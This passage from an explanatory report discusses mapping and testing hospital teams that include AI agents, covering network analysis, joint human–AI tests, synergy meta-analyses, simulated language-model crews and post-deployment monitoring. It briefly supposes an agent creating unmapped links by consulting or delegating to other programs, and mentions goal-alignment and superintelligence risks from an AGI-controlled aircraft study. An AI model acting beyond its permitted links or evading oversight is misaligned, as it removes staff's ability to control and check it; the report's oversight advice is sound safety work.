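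An observer using DiCoT would probably notice that when the physician explains a change at the bedside, the nurse looking after the next patient may overhear and be ready to help if bleeding starts. The network leaves out this overhearing. A phone message reaches only one person, but a small screen beside the pump showing the new rate and the reason would put this information back within the other nurse's horizon of observation. It makes sense to use DiCoT first, to find out what people actually tell each other, and then to draw the network and break its links each time the design changes.

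### What the maps miss

A link counts the same whether it carries a clear warning or a confusing one. Stanton and Harvey worked from one expert's account and had no recordings, so they couldn't show how often each message passed. Analysts use the broken-links method to examine what happens when information is missing, but a language model can easily supply information that is fluent and wrong. So for any link that starts at an agent, the analyst should also ask what would happen if the message were plausible but false, or meant for another patient.

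Stanton and Harvey broke one link at a time and suggested that later studies break several together. This quickly becomes a lot of work, since the redesigned hospital team has 19 links, which make 171 pairs, and each link carries several kinds of information. A practical shortcut is to look for links that could fail for the same reason. If the nurse's phone and the screen by the pump both use the hospital's wireless network, one fault can disconnect both.

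The results also depend on who does the analysis. Researchers tested the broken-links method and two rival methods by having three groups of people apply them on two occasions. All three methods were only weakly to moderately good at giving the same results both times and at matching a reference set of risks, and none was clearly better than the others.

Stanton and Harvey accept that nobody can know when such an analysis is complete. A hospital can roughly estimate how many hazards it has missed by asking two people to do the analysis separately. Suppose one finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The first person found 20 of the second's 30, or two-thirds. If the first person's 40 are also two-thirds of all the hazards, there are about 60 in total. The two lists together contain 50, so about ten are still missing. If both people interviewed the same staff, they probably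 overlooked some of the same hazards, which would make the real number higher.

Observation takes time and still misses rare events. An event that happens in one hour out of 100 has only about a one in three chance of occurring during 40 observed hours. Berndt also watched only in the mornings, when the hospital normally operated. If a team will use an agent at night, someone needs to watch the night shift, when there may be no pharmacist on the ward to ask.

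Sensors can do some of the observing. Vatral and colleagues applied DiCoT to student nurses practicing on a computerized manikin and identified four important areas: the two sides of the bed, its foot, and the space outside the room. They then used video to track which area a nurse was in, and eye-tracking glasses to record which equipment the nurse looked at. A person still had to decide which places and objects were important, and the case study covered only two training sessions. On a real ward, patients and staff would also have to agree to the cameras.

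There is little evidence yet that mapping a team makes it safer. Of the 37 studies of urgent hospital care that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, 30 used qualitative methods such as observation and interviews. These methods are good for describing how a team works, but a hospital would need to compare error rates to show that a map had prevented mistakes.

Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, also applied broken links, together with a related method, to an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by an artificial general intelligence. They grouped the risks into sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, superintelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. Conventional safety management had not dealt with the goal alignment and superintelligence risks. The exercise can help designers think of questions early, but the links on the map are guesses because there is no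 real crew to observe.

A map of a mixed team can also go out of date between two shifts if a supplier updates the agent, whereas people's habits usually change over months. The updated agent might give shorter reasons, or wait for a second test before lowering a rate, even though the arrows on the map stay the same. An agent that chooses its own steps may also consult another program or hand work to it, creating links that the map doesn't show.

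The hospital can prevent some of this by giving the agent access only to the links on the map and checking its logs for any others. The contract should require the supplier to announce each update in advance. Only five of the 19 links in the invented hospital involve the agent, so staff could recheck those five before using the new version with patients.

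## How to test people and software agents together

A map can show how a wrong dose would reach a nurse, but not whether the nurse would notice it. To find that out, a hospital has to test the agent with the people who will use it. This test is needed even if the agent did well on old cases and the staff are well trained, because they may still perform poorly together.

### Why separate scores are not enough

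Take a nurse who judges 80 percent of cases correctly and a program that judges 90 percent correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both are right in 72 cases out of 100, only the program is right in 18, only the nurse is right in 8, and both are wrong in 2. If the nurse sees the program's answer and chooses between it and their own, the number of cases they get right together is

72 + 18s + 8k

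where s is the share of the 18 cases in which the nurse switches to the program's right answer, and k is the share of the 8 in which the nurse keeps their own.

| What the nurse does when they disagree | s | k | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the program | 1 | 0 | 90 |
| Never follows it | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Follows it half the time, at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 85 |
| Usually picks the right answer | 0.9 | 0.75 | 94 |
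| Usually picks the wrong answer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 79 |

The nurse's and the program's separate scores are the same in every row. The pair beats the program alone only if the nurse saves more of the 8 cases that only the nurse gets right than they lose of the 18 that only the program gets right. The pair's score also depends on how much their correct answers overlap. If the program is right whenever the nurse is, the nurse can't correct any of its errors, and the pair can't score more than 90.

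*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides the effect of AI help into what the AI adds to a person's knowledge and what the person loses by using the advice badly. One such mistake it examines is treating the advice as independent when it rests on evidence the person has already seen.

### The nursing experiment

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, tested how nurses use predictions that a patient is about to need emergency care. The journal npj Digital Medicine published the experiment in 2025.

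Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study of 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed 10 past intensive care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

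Participants always saw the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied what the AI added: nothing, a percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, notes marking the relevant data, or both.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that participants did 53 to 67 percent better with AI predictions than without them when the predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading.

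The loss can exceed 100 percent because the researchers measured it against how well participants told emergencies from non-emergencies without AI. If participants' average concern without AI was 7 for emergencies and 3 for other patients, the gap would be 4 points. A 100 percent loss would reduce that gap to zero, and a 120 percent loss would mean participants were slightly more concerned about the patients who were not in danger than about those who were.

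The notes made no significant difference when participants could also see a prediction, even if the marked data didn't support that prediction. Rayo thinks the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else. Notes without a prediction had a similar but weaker effect.

The AI did badly on some cases that participants handled easily alone, so each should have been able to make up for the other's errors. But when participants saw a misleading prediction from the AI, they got those cases wrong too. Further analysis suggested that they couldn't reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, and the researchers do not think the participants had stopped trying.

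An average would hide most of this. If nine predictions in ten were as good as the best in the experiment and one in ten was as bad as the worst, then using the middle of each range, the average change would be

0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108 ≈ 43 percent better

A hospital that looked only at this figure would probably buy the program without learning that, for one patient in ten, its nurses could no longer tell whether the patient was in danger.

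Nearly all the participants were students, and they worked alone. A nurse on a ward can look at the patient or ask a colleague, so the experiment doesn't show how often a whole team would make the same mistake.

More experienced people may also resist bad advice better. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* first estimated how an AI's recommendations would have worked for 6,928 past patients. The recommendations looked better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but not for patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems. The study then gave 228 critical care physicians this AI's advice on complex cases.

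Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose one of the best treatments in 56 percent of decisions. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been 32 percent. When the advice was poor, they often chose a treatment close to the recommended one, such as a slightly different amount of fluid. These choices were much more likely to be good than choices that differed more from the recommendation. A few physicians said the advice had made them reconsider the case.

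That is encouraging, but the physicians did not do significantly better with AI than without it (47 percent). They were also about as likely to adopt a recommendation unchanged when it was poor as when it was good. Physicians who saw a list of treatments to avoid did worse than those who saw a single recommendation, although the researchers had hoped that less prescriptive advice would protect physicians' independent judgment. A designer could not have predicted this difference from the AI's accuracy, since the same AI produced both kinds of advice.

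### A test that includes failures

Since 2020, the Ohio State group has used a method it calls Joint Activity Testing. Its three rules are to test the technology with people, to use a range of difficult cases in which the AI does well, moderately and badly, and not to assume that fixing each discovered fault will make the system safe. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, similarly used simulated consultations that were designed to be difficult. They looked at whether a voice-based assistant improved diagnoses and whether it led to overreliance.

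For the invented heparin agent, a hospital could prepare cases like these, taking some of the failures from the broken links on its map.

| Agent's performance | Test case | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Right dose, based on the latest blood test | How quickly the patient gets it |
| Mediocre | Right to lower the dose, but by too little | Whether the pharmacist or nurse questions the amount |
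| Poor | Raises the dose because of an old result | Who stops it, and how much extra heparin the patient would get |
| Absent | No message after an overdue test | How long the team takes to notice |

Nurses, pharmacists and physicians should be tested together in a simulated ward, because one of them may catch what another misses. Each case should go to some teams with the agent and to others without it. No team should see the same case twice, because its members would remember the answer.

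The hospital should then compare the teams separately at each level of the agent's performance, and decide beforehand what result would be unacceptable. A reasonable minimum is that when the agent fails, teams with it do not do much worse than teams without it. They may do a little worse because the agent has distracted them, and the hospital has to weigh that against the gains when the agent works.

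Small tests can detect only large effects. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 60 percent correct, a hospital needs about 80 decisions with the agent and 80 without. With ten teams in each group, each team would have to face eight cases in which the agent fails. In practice they would need more, because decisions by the same team tend to be alike. Most of the Ohio State group's earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants.

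A team that catches three bad doses in an hour of testing will start to distrust the agent, whereas months might pass between failures on a real ward. A hospital can spread the test over several sessions and start with a long run of good advice, but staff who know they are being tested will probably still be more alert than usual. The team is therefore likely to do better in the test than in practice.

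If the team fails the test, the supplier may fix the fault and ask the hospital to repeat the same cases. A good result would show that the supplier had fixed those cases, but the hospital needs new cases to find out whether staff can now recover from a failure they haven't seen before.

Testing people and software agents together takes much more time and expertise than testing the program alone. The Ohio State group is developing software and a step-by-step guide to make joint tests easier to run.

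### When the pair beats the better of the two

A joint test can measure whether people do better with AI than without it, or whether the combination does better than either the people or the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 106 experiments, published from January 2020 to June 2023, that allowed both comparisons. They measured differences as g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

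People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were the stronger partner (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to follow advice. They cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which people did two tasks with help from an AI that was 73 percent accurate at each. People identified birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better on the reviews by letting the AI decide.

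Comparing a person and a program working together with the better of the two alone is slightly unfair to the combination. Even if the two are equally good, one will score higher by luck in a given experiment, and the combination has to beat that score. In a hospital, the law or basic safety may also require a person to make the decision. It then makes more sense to compare the combination with people alone.

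Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using software agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, and the pattern was the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, or −0.20 when unusual experiments were excluded).

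Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, and the researchers tested many possible explanations without correcting for how many they tested. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the experiments probably used models that are now well out of date.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 help explain when combining people with software agents improves results. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased lists greatly reduced the benefit. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared forecasts of how well new ventures would do. Combining the best human's predictions with those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no improvement over Gemini alone. The researchers combined the forecasts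 afterward, so nobody could ask the model to explain its predictions.

Conversation may matter a great deal to how well people perform with a software agent. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analyzed answers by 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Working alone, people got 55.5 percent right. When they could talk with GPT-4o, they gained 24 percentage points and did better than GPT-4o alone. Working with a much weaker model, which got only 39 percent right by itself, still added 16 points. People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone.

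The same analysis of a different experiment, in which 1,621 people received advice from an AI but couldn't reply to it, gave the opposite result. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The two experiments used different questions and different AI systems, so they don't prove that conversation caused the difference. The nursing students couldn't question the red bar either, and a hospital could test whether that matters by trying the same agent with and without a way to ask it for reasons.

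Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working alone and skill at working with AI are partly separate. The highest correlation they estimated was 0.64, so solo skill explained at most about 41 percent of the differences in skill with AI. People who were good at working out what the AI knew did better when working with it, but not when working alone. A hospital therefore can't assume its best unaided nurses will also be the best at supervising an agent.

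People may need practice to acquire that skill, and most experiments give them very little. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. Participants learned whether their answers were right in only 10 of them. When participants received both this feedback and explanations from the AI, the person and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two working alone (g = 0.30, though the data are compatible with no gain), but with explanations and no feedback, they did worse (g = −0.31).

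None of these studies directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between them may explain the results. It is still plausible that feedback helps, because people who never learn the right answer can't find out which explanations to believe. Staff should get this feedback in training, since on a ward the outcome may come days later or not at all.

### Reasoning, memory and attention

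*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for dividing work so that a team with AI does better than people or AI alone. The framework is organized around three functions that any team has to perform.

| Function | The AI's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Keeps track of goals, points out assumptions and inconsistencies | Judge values and context, challenge the AI, take responsibility |
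| Memory | Stores and finds past decisions, keeps track of who knows what | Check the sources, add knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Attention | Watches all the data constantly and sorts the alarms | Deal with unusual and ambiguous cases |

People also decide how the team is organized, including who can overrule whom, and the AI helps keep the agreed procedures going. The framework has much in common with Hutchins's approach, since it treats memory and attention as things a team can have. But it also resembles the 1951 list of what people and machines each do better, and a designer could misuse it in the same way, by assigning all the monitoring to the AI and assuming people will notice what it misses.

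The nursing experiment tested a very similar assumption. Participants could handle some patients whom the AI misjudged, but they lost most of this ability when they saw its prediction. An alert that points to a patient without giving a prediction might do less damage, and a hospital could easily test this.

The evidence on reasoning is also weaker than Gonzalez and colleagues suggest. They write that teams do best when people actively question the AI, and cite the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Vaccaro and colleagues examined explanations and confidence ratings, which made no significant difference. They did not compare people who questioned advice with people who accepted it. Gonzalez and colleagues also claim that clinicians trained to question AI do better, but they cite an experiment about how patients rate medical consultations.

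They also name classification and diagnosis under uncertainty as the best tasks for such teams. The 2024 analysis found losses on tasks where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27), which include many diagnoses. Both could be true if teams gain only when people and AI make different errors and people can tell whose answer to trust.

The best evidence on memory comes from human teams, which do better when members know who knows what. A program that tracks this could plausibly help, but the biology team that Lindley and colleagues followed didn't always check its shared notes. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, concludes that adding an AI teammate does not automatically help, because a team's thinking depends on how its members interact as well as on what each can do.

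Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from laboratories, small deployments and prototypes. Their most useful suggestion is to measure how a team works as well as whether it gets the right answer. For example, a nurse on one team may catch the agent's mistake within a minute, while another team misses a mistake that happens not to matter. Both teams give the right dose, but only the first is likely to do well next time.

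### Crews made of language models

Bringing ten people together for a day is expensive, so a designer might first test the agent with a simulated crew. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) built such crews in *TEAM-SimHRA* to study failures in nuclear control rooms. Three language model agents played a supervisor, a coordinator and an operator. Each had instructions about its knowledge, duties, rank and behavior under stress. In every round, the program updated the plant's state, and the agents read the whole conversation before replying.

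The researchers simulated two accidents. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the crew misunderstood the state of the reactor for 138 minutes, and the simulated crew took 134.8 minutes to correct the same mistake. At Chernobyl in 1986, senior staff continued a dangerous test, and the simulated junior staff yielded to their seniors as the real ones had.

These matches are less impressive than they look because the instructions already described how each character tended to behave. A moderator agent also watched for behavior that didn't fit the history, such as an implausibly early recovery, and secretly corrected the character responsible. The models' training data probably included accounts of both accidents too. Even so, only 43.5 percent of the results for Three Mile Island and 52.6 percent for Chernobyl passed the researchers' plausibility check.

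A better trial would use an invented accident, have no moderator, and give each character only the messages that a real person in that role could see or hear. When every agent reads everything, the simulation removes the limits on observation that cause many failures in real teams.

Simulated crews can still catch simple faults cheaply. A designer could run the heparin agent through 500 simulated nights and look for orders without a reason, or holds that nobody lifts. A message that a simulated nurse can't understand, even with perfect recall and no fatigue, will probably also confuse a real nurse at four in the morning.

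A hospital can use simulated crews to reject a bad design, but it needs to test a design with real people before approving it. A simulation can't show how strongly a red bar will influence a real nurse, or whether the nurse will hear an alarm from the next room. If the simulated staff run on the same model as the agent, they may also make the same mistakes and approve a dose that a pharmacist would question.

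### What to measure after installation

Testing should continue once the agent is in use, but few studies have done this. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a 2026 review, found 13 reports that met its criteria, and only two of them evaluated AI in live work with nurses.

The most important measure is what happens to patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that, in a hospital study, an early-warning system called CONCERN shortened the average stay by more than half a day and lowered the risk of sepsis by 7.5 percent. Patients were also about 25 percent more likely to move to intensive care, which could have looked like a bad sign if the researchers had measured nothing else.

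Patient outcomes change slowly and for many reasons, so a hospital also needs measures that respond sooner. *NAIL-G*, a proposed framework for nurses' use of AI, suggests tracking the number of AI-related incidents and near misses each quarter, the time taken to deal with them, and the share of AI recommendations that someone independently checks. A rise in reported near misses may only mean that staff have become more willing to report them.

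The number of overrides, when staff reject the agent's advice, is easy to collect but can be misleading. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations in a quarter, of which 50 are wrong. Staff override 60, including 30 of the wrong ones, so 20 wrong recommendations get through. In the next quarter, staff override 40. If the agent made 20 errors and staff caught 16, both the agent and the staff have improved. If it made 50 errors again and staff caught 20, then 30 wrong recommendations got through, and staff are probably checking less carefully.

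To tell these apart, someone who doesn't know what the agent advised has to check a random sample of the cases in which staff accepted its recommendation. If a check of 200 cases finds no errors, the true error rate among accepted recommendations is probably below 1.5 percent.

The hospital's figures for unaided work should cover real outages as well as planned practice. Outages are especially informative because nobody has prepared for them, but they may happen on unusually difficult days, for instance when a network fault has disabled other equipment too.

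Some events should trigger a retest regardless of the figures, such as updating the agent, allowing it to do something new, using it with a different group of patients, or losing many of the staff who took the original test. A minor update might need only a dozen cases, mostly ones in which the agent fails, while a new permission needs the full test.

The hospital can set limits for the figures in advance. If staff normally override 60 recommendations in 1,000, chance alone will rarely take the number below about 37 or above about 83. A count outside that range, or a clear fall in unaided results, should lead to a sample check and, if the cause is unclear, a retest.

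A single near miss can be enough if the agent gave bad advice, everyone accepted it, and the patient escaped harm by luck. Nobody overrode the agent, so the override count won't include the near miss, and the hospital will learn of it only if someone reviews the case and reports it.
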